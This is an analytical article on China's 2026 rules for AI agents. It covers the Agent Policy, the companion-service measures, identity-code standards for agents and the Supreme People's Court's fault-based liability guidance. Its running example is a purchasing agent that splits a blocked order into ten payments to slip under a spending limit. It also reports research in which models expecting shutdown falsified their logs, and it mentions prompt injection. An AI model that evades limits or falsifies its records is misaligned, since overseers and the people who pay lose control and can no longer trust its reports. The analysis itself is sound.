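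Finance isn't one of the four fields in item 3, though regulators seem very unlikely to leave an agent that approves loans to self-assessment. The newsletter Geopolitechs expects strict filing, testing and auditing for agents in financial risk control, medical diagnosis, government approvals, courts and public security. The forecast is sensible, but it is the newsletter's own, and three of its five examples fall outside item 3. A bank that wants to deploy a lending agent can't tell from the Agent Policy whether it will have to file anything. Until the CAC and the financial regulators decide, it has to work from the existing rules for banks.

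Item 3 has a more direct route to binding rules than the other item, though the agencies promised only to "support" mandatory standards. The mandatory standard that the CAC proposed in March would apply to agents in any field, so it could cover the cartridge agent, which healthcare or transport standards would not.

### Testers, platforms and credit ratings

Item 12 calls for outside specialists to test agents in fields where officials don't test them themselves. They would examine an agent's functions, performance, quality and compliance, and users could consult the results when choosing a product. The agencies also want testers and certifiers to recognise one another's results, which would save a developer from paying for the same test several times.

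This could help the office worker more than any approval button. A tester who tries an oversized order once can discover the splitting trick for thousands of offices. But if the tester checks only whether each payment stays within the limit, the cartridge agent passes. The agencies don't specify who pays for the tests, and if developers choose and pay their own testers, they have a reason to prefer lenient ones. Mutual recognition could then make this worse, because a certificate from the most lenient tester would be accepted everywhere.

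In item 13 the agencies ask industry associations and major companies to write common rules on agents' functions, algorithm governance, intellectual property and fair competition. An industry pact followed later in the year. Large companies know the technology well, but they are also rivals. For example, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba probably would not have agreed on a definition of fair competition during the week of the dispute over the phone assistant.

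Item 14 proposes credit ratings for companies in the agent business. Industry organisations would run the scheme and look for misuse of technology, pressure on users to spend, false advertising and concealed defects. Joining is voluntary, so a company that conceals defects has little reason to join. That could change if app stores or corporate customers required a good rating, but then small developers might in practice have to join. The agencies also mention disciplinary action against offenders but say it must be lawful, which means that the power to punish has to come from other rules.

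### What took effect on 15 July

The three agencies issued the Agent Policy as "implementation opinions", with no commencement date and no penalties. Many of its verbs are "explore", "encourage" and "support". Where item 11 mentions filing, testing and recalls, it ties them to existing laws, regulations, regulatory requirements and security standards. A regulator that wants to fine a company for failing to file an agent must therefore base both the duty to file and the fine on these existing rules.

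The agencies' account is consistent with this. In a press Q&A that Geopolitechs translates alongside the policy, a CAC official described the next steps as supporting policies, monitoring and "dynamic adjustment", and gave no date when companies had to start complying. Xinhua's report on the government's English website calls the document "implementation guidelines".

The date of 15 July comes from Article 32 of the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-like Interaction Services, which are easy to confuse with the Agent Policy. *China's new AI rules*, Sarah Zhao's analysis for a privacy professionals' association, groups AI ethics, agents and human-like AI as three developments that China introduced in July 2026, although the agencies had published the Agent Policy on 8 May. News reports about the human-like services also called chatbot characters "agents", sometimes in articles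 that also discussed the Agent Policy.

| | Agent Policy | Measures on human-like services |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Policy opinion | Departmental rule, Order No. 21 |
| Issued by | Three agencies | Five agencies |
| Published | 8 May 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| In force | No date | 15 July 2026 |
| Covers | AI agents in general | Public services that offer continuous emotional interaction |
| Penalties | None | Warnings, suspension, closure of the service, fines of up to 200,000 yuan |

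*Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at MIIT, as saying that users "must" keep a right to veto an agent's decisions. That wording makes the policy sound firmer than it is. Item 6 expresses this aim, but a provider does not yet break a law merely by ignoring it. Ignoring it would still be unwise, because officials have announced what they want and can later write it into a departmental rule or a mandatory standard.

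### Binding rules for AI companions

The measures on human-like services apply to companies that offer the public in mainland China an AI that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and communication style and provides "continuous emotional interaction". City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026) gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples. Article 2 excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless they involve continuous emotional interaction. Regulators narrowed the measures from the December 2025 draft, which covered human-like AI in general, according to AI Safety in China.

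The exclusion depends on how a service behaves, so calling a product a work assistant doesn't exempt it. A homework tutor that spends every evening comforting a lonely child might well be covered. The cartridge agent is not covered, even if it makes bad purchases, because nobody has an emotional relationship with it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that the measures probably also exclude services for internal use and seem unlikely to reach providers based abroad.

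The measures will cover some agents that take actions. The agent that chats with a lonely pensioner every evening and then asks to order a massage chair probably offers continuous emotional interaction. Article 8 forbids providers from using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, and from flattering users into emotional dependence. The pensioner's family could report a breach of the measures to a regulator, whereas item 5 of the Agent Policy gives them no breach to report. They would still have to show that the agent manipulated the pensioner rather than merely asked to order the chair.

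#### When the provider has to step in

Article 13 increases the provider's duties as the danger to the user grows. If the provider discovers that a user is in extreme emotional distress, the AI must promptly produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly about to commit suicide or is in similar danger, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must ask for that contact and the user's age in the service agreement.

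The draft had required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations such as suicidal thoughts. AI Safety in China describes the change as removing a duty that companies would have struggled to carry out at scale. Phoning a relative costs less than keeping trained staff on duty all night, but help takes longer to reach the user, and some users will have named a contact who doesn't answer or who is part of the problem.

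The stronger duties begin once the provider "discovers" the danger. Article 13 also requires providers to identify the risks that users face, while respecting their privacy. Without that requirement, a company could avoid the stronger duties by not looking for danger. But identifying risks is in tension with respecting privacy, because a provider can only notice a suicidal message by analysing very private conversations. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told Song Xinyue and Wen Muxia (宋欣悦、温沐夏, 2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, that these services are particularly hard to supervise because they are one-to-one and private.

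#### Children

The final rules protect minors more strictly than the draft did. Article 14 bans virtual relatives, virtual partners and similar intimate relationships for anyone under 18, even with a parent's consent. Providers need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must also offer a mode for minors with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

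All of this depends on the provider knowing that the user is a child. Song and Wen recall a 2025 case in which an AI character kept sending sexual messages to a girl who had told it she was ten, so no age check was needed to learn her age. Xue thinks a provider must respond to such signs by checking identity or age again, even if the user passed an initial check as an adult. If regulators apply the measures that way, a company that accepted a false birth date at registration could not simply blame the child.

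Adults also receive some protection. Providers must make clear that users are talking to an AI, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without the character trying to keep the conversation going. Users can copy or delete their chat histories. Providers need separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information from those chats, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise.

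#### Security assessments and fines

Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial branch of the CAC in any of these cases:

- it launches a human-like service or adds such functions to an existing one
- new technology changes the service significantly
- the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- the service may create risks to national security or the public interest
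- the CAC or another competent department specifies a further case

Launching a service requires an assessment, however few users it has. The user thresholds matter more for services that existed before 15 July or have grown since their last assessment. The assessment must cover users' ages, how long they stay online, and how the provider detects and handles users in extreme situations. Provincial officials review the reports every year and can inspect a company that has not done its assessment properly. App stores must check for the assessment and refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

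Where other statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. A provider that refuses to comply, or whose breach is serious, can lose the right to offer the service and be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the breach harms someone's life or health, the fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan. A large technology company would not change its product to avoid fines of this size, but it might to avoid removal from the app stores.

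Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin welcome the measures as China's first dedicated rules for these services but criticise their definitions and their treatment of the regulated parties. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董慧娟、汪彬, 2026) they recommend separate duties for direct and indirect providers. This would help when a companion app uses another company's model, because the app company can see that a user is in distress but the model company may be the only one able to change how the AI replies. They would also consider users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection, since a healthy 70-year-old may be in less danger from an AI companion than a depressed 30-year-old.

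### The customised characters disappear

Tencent withdrew customised characters from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, according to Song and Wen. Users of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot app, learned on the night of Friday 3 July that its "agent" feature would go offline on 15 July. The next morning, Alibaba announced that Qwen's human-like and user-created agents would go offline on 10 July and its wider agent functions on 15 July.

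China's largest AI companies closed persona chatbots, which had fixed personalities and which people used for role-play, language practice and writing. *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (China Economic Review, 2026), which summarises Caixin's reporting, distinguishes these from agents that shop, book or automate office work. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) describes how a user could turn the general chatbot into a named assistant, a tutor or a companion with its own tone. The apps called all of them 智能体, the Chinese word for "agents", so the headlines alone could suggest that the companies were giving up on agents altogether.

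Some of these characters did nothing that the new measures regulate. A tutor who corrects someone's English, for example, falls under the exclusion for education unless the lessons become more like friendship. The companies still closed the whole feature, which Xue attributes mainly to compliance costs and uncertainty about the rules. He points out that people understand "emotion" differently, so a company can't easily tell when a conversation becomes emotional interaction, and some would rather stop the service than guess. With characters that users write themselves, the provider would have to judge each one, and perhaps judge it again whenever the conversation changed direction.

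The companies' own explanations are less detailed. Doubao's notice cited "product function adjustments". Liu Dingding, an internet industry commentator interviewed by Ma and Zhang, suggested that the platforms wanted to prevent third parties from misusing the characters and to spend less on features that earned little. The commercial explanation has some support, because Doubao had introduced paid functions focused on office work at the end of June.

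ByteDance stayed in the companion business, though. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that the company's notice, which Bloomberg News saw, sent users to a separate companion app. A separate app would let ByteDance ask for ages and emergency contacts, and interrupt long conversations, without imposing these measures on people who use Doubao to write emails. The new rules therefore look like a large part of the reason for the change, but nobody at ByteDance has confirmed this.

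Regulators were already acting against customised characters before the measures took effect. On 26 June Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant "agents", according to Ma and Zhang. They describe characters on such platforms that impersonated official bodies, offered vulgar or extreme role-play, or collected personal information without permission. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, removed some characters that helped people gamble on sports. Older rules on content and personal information already covered much of this conduct.

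Some users complained about the closures on the social media platform Weibo, saying they were losing a companion they had talked to for a long time. Doubao gave its users until 15 October to view and export their conversations, but Qwen users could no longer open theirs once the feature closed. The measures entitle users to copy their chat histories, but that right took effect on 15 July, five days after Qwen planned to switch off its human-like characters.

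### Public institutions with their own limits

Item 11 leaves regulators to decide which uses of agents to allow, but some public institutions, including courts, have begun to set limits for their own work. The agencies want agents to organise case materials, review evidence and draft legal documents (item 30 of the Agent Policy). A Shenzhen-led group published a guide to agents in courts in May 2026, the same month as the policy. A rule that judges must decide cases would not be enough to prevent an agent from leaving out a witness statement when it summarises a file, and that omission can affect a judgment even if the agent makes no decisions.

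In October 2025, the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission had issued guidelines on AI models to government offices. CSET published an English translation, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, with a short introduction. The guidelines encourage central, provincial and local offices to use AI to speed up paperwork, make surveillance more effective and predict events such as natural disasters and market fluctuations. They also warn offices against adopting models indiscriminately and urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as the levels above them. They don't recommend particular models or explain how to choose one.

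The guidelines are about models, but they also encourage offices to explore agents, according to *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Peking University. Offices can obtain an agent as a standard software service, connect it to their existing systems through a programmable interface, or have a supplier build one.

When counties share a system, the province can test the model once for all of them, which helps because a county office is unlikely to have anyone who can test it properly. But sharing also separates the people who choose a system from those who use it. If a county's agent wrongly rejects a shopkeeper's permit application, the shopkeeper will complain to the county. The county may know only that the province supplied the model, and the province may never have seen the application or the instructions the county gave the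 agent.

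## June 2026: identity codes and records connect an action to a company

Anyone investigating the shopkeeper's rejected permit would need to know that the county's and the province's records describe the same agent before matching them. For the cartridge purchase, they would have to match records from a payment firm, an agent provider and an office. On 26 June 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation announced a national standard that could link such records through an identity code unique to each agent. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites state television's description of a unified identity framework for all AI agents. That framework is still an ambition, since companies don't have to follow the standard and its promoters had issued just over 2,000 codes by late July, according to Yicai.

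### Seven voluntary documents

The series, *Artificial Intelligence — Agent Interconnection* (GB/Z 185-2026), should help agents from different companies recognise one another and work together. The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the drafting. Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* names Huawei, Tsinghua University and the business software company Inspur among the participants, and all three joined the first pilots of the protocol in December 2025. The Russian technology site iXBT and the catalogue entry for Part 2 in PlusStd's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both date the series to 22 May, shortly before the announcement.

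The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains the seven parts. Part 1 sets out the overall architecture. Part 2 covers how registrars compose, assign and manage identity codes, and Part 3 covers registration, accounts, credentials and the checks on them. Part 4 covers descriptions of what an agent can do, and Part 5 covers how other agents search those descriptions. Part 6 covers agents working in pairs, groups or a mixture of the two, and Part 7 covers their use of outside tools.

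GB/Z stands for a "guiding technical document", a form China uses for technology that is still developing. It carries even less weight than the voluntary GB/T standards. MIIT writes that two agents "shall" authenticate each other before they interact, but this applies only to companies that choose to follow the standard. Companies could come under more pressure to do so. The mandatory standard that the CAC proposed in March would require some form of agent identification, and its drafters could easily refer to these codes. Large platforms could also refuse to deal with agents without them.

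The three agencies had called for much of this in the Agent Policy in early May. In item 3, they promote standards for an Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP). In item 4, they propose exploring registration platforms where people could look up an agent's developer, deployment method, interfaces and compliance certificates (Geopolitechs' translation). Parts 2 to 5 of the standard are a technical design for something like this, with digital identities, declared capabilities and a search function. Item 4 also calls for research on "compliant payments", but MIIT's explanation of the standard doesn't mention payments.

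### A code and a credential

Companies called identity registration service providers assign the codes. MIIT describes the codes as hierarchical but doesn't list their fields. *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the fields for a closely related design, which divides the system into nearly the same five domains as the national standard. The team works at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and Liu presented the protocols earlier in *ACPs* (2025). The 2026 text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may post with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Posting a draft gives it no official standing.

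In this design, a code may contain:

- the registration centre that issued it
- the agent's provider
- a serial number for the agent and for the particular running copy, or "instance"
- a check code

A check code normally catches copying errors, as the last character of a Chinese identity card number does. It can't show that an agent is entitled to the identity code it presents, because anyone who has seen the code can repeat it. To show that, the agent needs a credential, which Liu and colleagues define as a tamper-resistant data object such as a certificate or token.

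Under the national standard, the registrar verifies the agent, then opens an account, assigns the code and issues the credential. When two agents meet, each checks the other's credential. In Liu and colleagues' version, each checks that the credential is authentic and has not expired, and that the issuer has not suspended or revoked it. If the credential is a certificate, the agent normally also signs a new message with a secret key, which shows that it holds the key and hasn't merely copied the certificate. The agents settle what each may access only after these checks.

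The instance number matters because MIIT writes that each code corresponds to one agent, but a provider may run a million copies of the same shopping agent for a million customers. A code shared by all the copies would identify only the provider. Giving each copy its own code would come close to identifying the customer, but it would make the register enormous. In *AWiki*, a presentation of a rival Chinese system, Chang (2026) says agent identities must scale to around ten billion.

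### Tracing the cartridges

Suppose the employer discovers the 48,000 yuan and wants to know how it happened. A complete trace would have five links.

| Link | In the cartridge purchase | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to paying account | Ten payments of 4,800 yuan left the employer's account | Exists in the payment firm's records |
| Payment to agent | The payment record includes the agent's identity code | Planned at most; the standard doesn't oblige payment firms to record a code |
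| Agent to provider | A register names the company behind the code | Exists for the few agents with codes; the CAC's older register covers filed services |
| Provider to account holder | The provider matches the code and the time to a customer | Exists where the provider has verified its customers and kept its logs |
| Account holder to permission | A log shows the worker's instruction and the limit in force | Depends on the provider and the employer; the agencies are still exploring traceable records |

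The supplier can stop at the first link because it has a contract with the employer and already knows who paid. The employer needs the remaining links, and the second will probably be the hardest to establish, especially if the agent paid by simulating taps on a screen. The employer could still search the CAC's register for the company behind an app, but only if it already knew which app was involved.

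The record of the worker's instruction is also easy to lose, because the network logs that the Cybersecurity Law requires need not include a sentence such as "buy ten cartridges, 5,000 yuan". If the provider kept only the spending limit, the employer could prove what the limit was but would struggle to prove what the worker had meant by it.

### Which agent, whose control, whose fault

Even a perfect trace of this kind shows only whose agent made the payments. Similarly, a car's number plate identifies the car, and a register names its keeper, but someone else may have been driving, and the driver may have done nothing wrong.

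The provider, the employer and the worker each controlled part of what the cartridge agent did, but the register would list only the provider. It might not list the model developer.

Tracing an action to a company does not settle who was at fault, though a court may use the trace as evidence. If the seller's page gave the wrong number of cartridges per box, the provider might be the first company investigators find and still not be to blame for the misreading, though the splitting would be harder to excuse. A provider that registers its agents properly is easier to find than one that doesn't, so an investigation that stops at the first company it finds risks punishing the more careful one.

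### Agents outside the register

An employee who runs OpenClaw at home can order cartridges from an ordinary website without registering anything. The agent looks to the seller like a customer with a browser. Mutual authentication would keep such an agent out of services that accept only registered agents, but a shop has little reason to close its website to everyone else.

Chang's AWiki gives private agents a different kind of identity. It uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs) as defined by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), where Chang co-chairs an agent protocol group. The holder controls a DID with a cryptographic key, so no central registrar has to approve it. A user can install AWiki as a skill, and Chang shows his own OpenClaw agent with a globally unique identity and a home page. A seller that dealt with this agent twice could tell that the same key was behind both orders, but not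 whose key it was unless somebody had checked. A person planning fraud would be unlikely to volunteer for that check.

Foreign agents pose a related problem, because a valid credential is useful only to someone who trusts its issuer. In Liu and colleagues' design, each network of agents can keep a list of the other networks it trusts, and searching across networks is optional. An American company's agent might have a valid credential that a Chinese supplier's system doesn't accept. According to Yicai, the standard's promoters have published an English translation, plan Russian and Arabic versions, and want to spread it in Southeast Asia. MIIT notes that foreign protocols such as MCP and A2A (Agent2Agent, from Google) have not produced a consensus either. Geopolitechs warns that the Chinese and American systems could become incompatible, but also reports that Huawei and Lenovo have joined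 a Linux Foundation association working on shared protocols for agents, including identity and authorisation.

China may first have to connect its own identity systems. In October 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology began trial operation of a separate identifier and identity network for agents, based on centres in Beijing, Xiamen and elsewhere (Li Zaishan, *Securities Times*). The network registers identifiers, verifies identities and helps agents find one another, which is much of what GB/Z 185 covers. The announcement doesn't say whether an agent registered in one system can use its identity in the other.

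### Agents that hire agents

Suppose the purchasing agent had used a second agent to compare prices, and the second had used a third to read the seller's page. Mutual authentication lets each agent identify only the agents it deals with directly, so the third agent's provider might not know that the office was involved. Matching the companies' logs would still be a problem.

*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), which is unrelated to the Chinese protocol with the same abbreviation, proposes cryptographic delegation chains for this purpose. In a chain of this general type, the worker signs a permission for the first agent, which signs a narrower one for the second, and so on. The last agent presents the whole chain, and whoever receives it can verify each signature back to the worker. A payment firm could check the chain before any money moved, which is much better than asking three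 companies for their logs afterwards.

However, signatures don't track total spending, so ten helpers with valid chains could still overspend together. The payment firm would also have to keep a running total of spending under the worker's original permission, which is difficult if the helpers pay through different firms.

### Stolen and hijacked identities

A thief who obtains an agent's credential and secret key passes every check, and tracing the thief's actions then leads to the victim. The Chinese standard lets registrars suspend and revoke credentials, but this works only after somebody notices the theft, and only if other agents check the credential's current status instead of relying on an earlier result.

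*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposed in April to make identities harder to steal by anchoring them in physical devices. If a security chip holds the key and never releases it, a thief has to control the machine itself. Requiring another device for each new identity also addresses "Sybil attacks", in which one operator creates masses of false identities. But providers routinely move software between cloud servers, which would separate it from the chip holding its key. By October, Drake had replaced "hardware-anchored" in the subtitle with "durable", although the accompanying tools still support security chips.

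An attacker may not need to steal an agent's identity, because an agent that follows a prompt injection on a web page still acts under its own valid one. The trace then leads accurately to the agent's provider and customer, but it is misleading because neither wanted the act. Only a record of what the agent had read would reveal the web page, and many logs contain only actions.

### Records that an agent can change

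In Liu and colleagues' architecture, a monitoring function on the agent's side exports the agent's logs. They write that it "should" protect the integrity of those logs, which in Internet-Drafts means a recommendation that allows exceptions. This protection ought to be a requirement, because researchers from the same university and China Mobile found that models that expected to be shut down could falsify their logs. A provider that trusts such logs might find ten entries for ten separate errands and no record of the blocked order that came before them.

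In Item 7 of the Agent Policy, the agencies propose exploring blockchain as one remedy, but only for "key application scenarios", which are unlikely to include buying stationery. *OpenA2A AIP* (2026), another Internet-Draft, uses a related technique called a Merkle log for identities and credentials. It also uses an append-only audit log, where software can add entries but can't alter old ones.

In a Merkle log, software computes a short fingerprint of every entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results until a single fingerprint remains. If someone changes even one character of an old entry, the log no longer matches its earlier final fingerprint, and anyone who kept that fingerprint can detect the change. A blockchain uses similar fingerprints and also spreads copies of the record among several parties, so that no single company can secretly rewrite it.

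This would help against the provider as well as the agent, since a provider facing a lawsuit also has a motive to alter its logs. But the technique protects an entry only after someone has written it. If the agent wrongly records that it bought ten cartridges for 48,000 yuan, a blockchain will preserve the mistake, and if the agent leaves out the blocked order, the blockchain won't contain it. A second record kept by someone else is often more useful. The payment firm's own log, which the agent can't access, would show the refusal followed by ten payments within seconds.

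### Who has to be trusted

The proposals differ most in who vouches for an agent. The Chinese standard relies on registrars. *Agent Identity Managenment* [sic] (2025), by Zheng, Liu and other Huawei engineers, proposes a similar arrangement in which a gateway manages identities using the agents' descriptions. *MACP* (2026) assigns the work to an "Agent Management Center", which also issues credentials. Someone with a complaint then has an organisation to approach, which can suspend an agent. But a mistake by that organisation can affect every agent it has registered.

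Singla does without central identity providers, and OpenA2A, like AWiki, uses DIDs. Drake takes a middle course, with a federated system in which several registries share the work. OpenA2A also provides a check on issuers by logging the credentials they issue, which makes a secretly issued duplicate easier to discover. It gives each agent a trust score based partly on its behaviour, which a careful seller might find useful, but the score doesn't give the supplier with ninety unwanted cartridges anyone to sue for its costs.

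The Chinese approach is clearly better for assigning responsibility because a registrar can require a company's verified name before issuing a code. Systems based on keys are better at including people who run their own agents and limiting the power of any one registrar. The approaches can be combined, for example by letting anyone create an identifier and requiring a verified name only before the agent spends money. All the IETF proposals are drafts, which lapse after six months unless renewed, and Huawei's lapsed in May 2026.

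### The case against universal codes

An agent with a permanent code gives every service the same identifier. If someone's agent books a clinic appointment, orders wine and writes to a lawyer, anyone able to compare the three services' records can link those actions to the same agent. Even without those records, a registrar may learn which agent is dealing with whom, and when, if every service asks it whether a credential is still valid. Liu and colleagues include real-time monitoring of agents' status and behaviour among the main features of their design, to support audits and transactions.

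Supporters can reply that the code identifies software. Item 4 would make product details searchable, such as the developer and certificates, while the customer's name would stay with the provider. This reply is convincing for a factory's scheduling agent but weaker for a personal agent, because a shop can link the code to a name and address as soon as the agent has a parcel delivered.

A second reply is that Chinese users have little anonymity to lose, because providers already verify their identities and payment firms see what they buy. But different companies hold these records under different account names, and a common code would make them much easier to combine. An agent may also handle a person's letters, appointments and purchases together, which few earlier services did.

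China's ID scheme for humanoid robots shows how much information a register can accumulate. A development zone in Beijing launched the scheme, and anyone who meets a robot in the street can scan its 29-digit code to see the manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the system also logs joint wear, battery status and AI training history, and that more than 28,000 robots already have codes. Joint wear is harmless maintenance data, but the nearest equivalent for a personal agent would be a history of its tasks.

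Better design could meet part of the objection. An agent could show each service a different code, with the registrar able to connect them only under a legal order. However, a shop that had banned a dishonest agent could then not warn other shops by passing on its code. Credentials that expire within hours would remove most of the need to check them with the registrar. An independent verifier, which Liu and colleagues allow for, would separate the organisation that issues credentials from the one that sees them in use. Regulators could also require codes only where money or safety is at stake, and let people's agents do things like look up recipes anonymously.

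Wrongful suspension is harder to prevent through technical design. A registrar with the power to disable dangerous agents could also disable a harmless one, by mistake or because an official dislikes its owner. If shops and banks start requiring codes, a blind person whose agent handles the shopping could lose access to all of them at once. Banks and apps can already close accounts, but a customer can usually go to another bank. MIIT's explanation provides for suspension, reactivation and revocation, but doesn't mention notice to the user or a right of appeal.

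## September 2026: the Supreme People's Court makes fault the general test

An investigator may be able to use an identity code to trace ten payments to the company behind the agent, but that doesn't make the company liable for the cost of the cartridges. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guidance on when such a company must pay. Under the 24-article Court Opinion, judges should ask whether the defendant was at fault, unless a statute sets a stricter standard for that kind of harm.

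The Court Opinion adds no new grounds for liability. Its drafters aimed to make full use of China's existing laws, according to the court's press statement.

Article 3, the main rule, refers judges to the Civil Code, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Product Quality Law and the Road Traffic Safety Law. If no statute provides for presumed-fault or no-fault liability, Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code applies, under which a person who infringes someone else's rights or interests through fault is liable for the harm. The burden of proof therefore depends on what the agent did. If it leaks a customer's phone number, the company that handled the number has to show that it was not at fault, but if it wastes the customer's money, the customer normally has to show that the company was at fault.

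### How judges should assess fault

Article 3 also lists what judges should weigh when they decide whether someone was at fault and how serious the fault was. They first consider the setting in which people used the AI, then its autonomy, transparency and risks, the precautions the companies took, and what the user could foresee and control.

**Autonomy.** The article doesn't specify whom a high degree of autonomy should count against. It makes more sense to expect greater care from the companies that decided how much the agent may do alone. The last factor supports this reading, because a user who makes fewer of the decisions can foresee and control less. A provider could argue that it is less to blame because it can't foresee what a very autonomous agent will do, but then a company could reduce its liability by giving its agent more freedom.

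**Transparency.** Judges should consider how transparent the technology and its accompanying information are. Customers can understand a settings page that explains whether a spending limit applies to each payment or to the whole task, but few could use a description of the model's internal workings.

**Potential risk** includes how far the harm could spread. A flaw in a company's in-house agent may cost that company some money, while the same flaw in a popular shopping agent could affect a million customers at once. The provider of the popular agent should therefore have to test it more thoroughly.

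Judges consider what developers and providers did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. This protects a company from blame for lacking a safeguard that did not yet exist. It is less clear how the test applies to known problems without a complete solution, such as prompt injection. A provider might have used every available defence and still have been careless to connect the agent to a bank account.

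As worded, the foresight and control factor concerns users' ability to foresee and control the harm from infringing acts that people commit with AI. It easily fits someone who makes a fake video of a neighbour. The office worker only wanted cartridges, so a judge would have to adapt the factor to an act the worker neither chose nor knew about.

Under Article 2, judges should also distinguish general models from specialised ones, and open models from closed ones, when they divide responsibility. The developer of a general model may not know that a customer has connected it to a purchasing system, but the company that built the purchasing agent does. A developer can correct a closed model for every user if it keeps the model on its own servers, but it can't correct the copies of an open model that people have downloaded.

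The Supreme People's Court did not rank or weight these factors, so two judges could reach different results on the same facts. It wants higher courts to take over lower-court cases that raise a new rule or need a uniform standard, according to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), a summary in People's Court Daily, the court system's newspaper.

### When a provider has to act on a complaint

Article 7 covers generated content that infringes someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. Suppose an agent that writes posts for a local news page accuses a shopkeeper of fraud without basis. The shopkeeper can send the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and her real identity. If the provider doesn't promptly stop generating the accusation or take other necessary measures, it is liable for the harm.

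If a user maliciously induced the system to produce the accusation, for instance with carefully written prompts, that user is liable. Once notified, the provider must stop the content and may also have to block the prompts that produce it. If the provider does nothing, the shopkeeper can sue both the provider and the user under Article 1195 of the Civil Code, the rule for websites that host other people's posts. The provider then shares liability for the additional harm its inaction allowed.

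People's Court Daily explains that the drafters borrowed this approach because they consider harm from generative AI very similar to ordinary online infringement. The comparison is weaker when no user asked for the false statement. The approach also means that a regulator can treat a company as a producer under the 2023 measures on generative AI, while a court treats the same company much like a host.

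Providers can't always wait for a notice, though. When the Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee reviewed the draft, it would not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes an online service jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights and failed to act. The Court Opinion has no separate article on this point, but a published commentary by its drafters addresses it. A provider that has seen its agent invent criminal charges against dozens of people would have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen another case.

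Someone in urgent danger can also ask for an injunction before the lawsuit ends. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) gives the example of a person whose altered face appears in false sexual claims, for whom waiting could cause harm that is hard to repair.

Notices and injunctions work best against ongoing conduct. They would stop an agent from repeating an accusation every day, but the agent had made all ten payments for the cartridges before anyone could have written a notice. Article 7 also covers only personality rights, so a judge would have to decide the purchase under the general fault rule.

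Article 5 of the Court Opinion, on privacy, treats it as an infringement to use AI to track and analyse someone's public accounts or phone number and obtain private information, if the purpose was to pry. But a manager may ask an agent only to "check this candidate's background", and the agent may, without being told to, work out where she lives and whom she is dating. Nobody then had the purpose that this part of Article 5 requires. The candidate would have a better chance with a claim under the Personal Information Protection Law, which presumes fault.

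### Products and services

Product law is stricter because a producer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took care. The injured person may also sue the seller. The Supreme People's Court therefore had to separate AI products from other AI, and it gave judges criteria for recognising a defect.

In *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang (孙昊亮), vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, describes this distinction as one of the Opinion's highlights. AI in a physical object, such as a self-driving car, acts directly on people's bodies and property and comes under product liability. Generative AI mainly produces digital information, which does not directly cause physical injury. Judges decide whether an AI product is defective by considering its nature and intended use, its ability to learn, and how much control the user had.

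The distinction is easy to apply to a delivery robot that hits a cyclist or a chatbot that invents a college campus. It is harder to apply to agents, because software without a body of its own can operate physical equipment. An agent on a distant server might open the wrong valve in a factory and burn a worker. The worker's lawyer would have a much easier argument for product liability if the same software ran in a control box the factory had bought, even though the injury would be the same.

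Machines that learn create a further difficulty, because the Product Quality Law lets a producer escape liability by proving that the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation. A cleaning robot might leave the factory in good order and later learn to save time by pushing furniture against the fire door. Its maker could argue that this is a new defect, but the maker also designed how the robot learns and could have prevented it from learning some behaviours. If judges accept the maker's argument, buyers will have less protection the more a machine changes after the sale.

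The Hangzhou court said Liang's chatbot was a service, and the purchasing agent probably is one too. It also injured nobody and damaged no property. Its provider would therefore face the fault test.

### Cars that drive themselves, and cars that help

The law has given little help to drivers who use assistance systems. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court confirmed, in five guiding criminal cases from February, that drivers remain fully responsible for safety after they switch such a system on. Current systems often return control very late. Liu Xi's (刘曦) *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026) describes a familiar pattern in which the system switches itself off one second before the crash, leaving the driver formally in charge.

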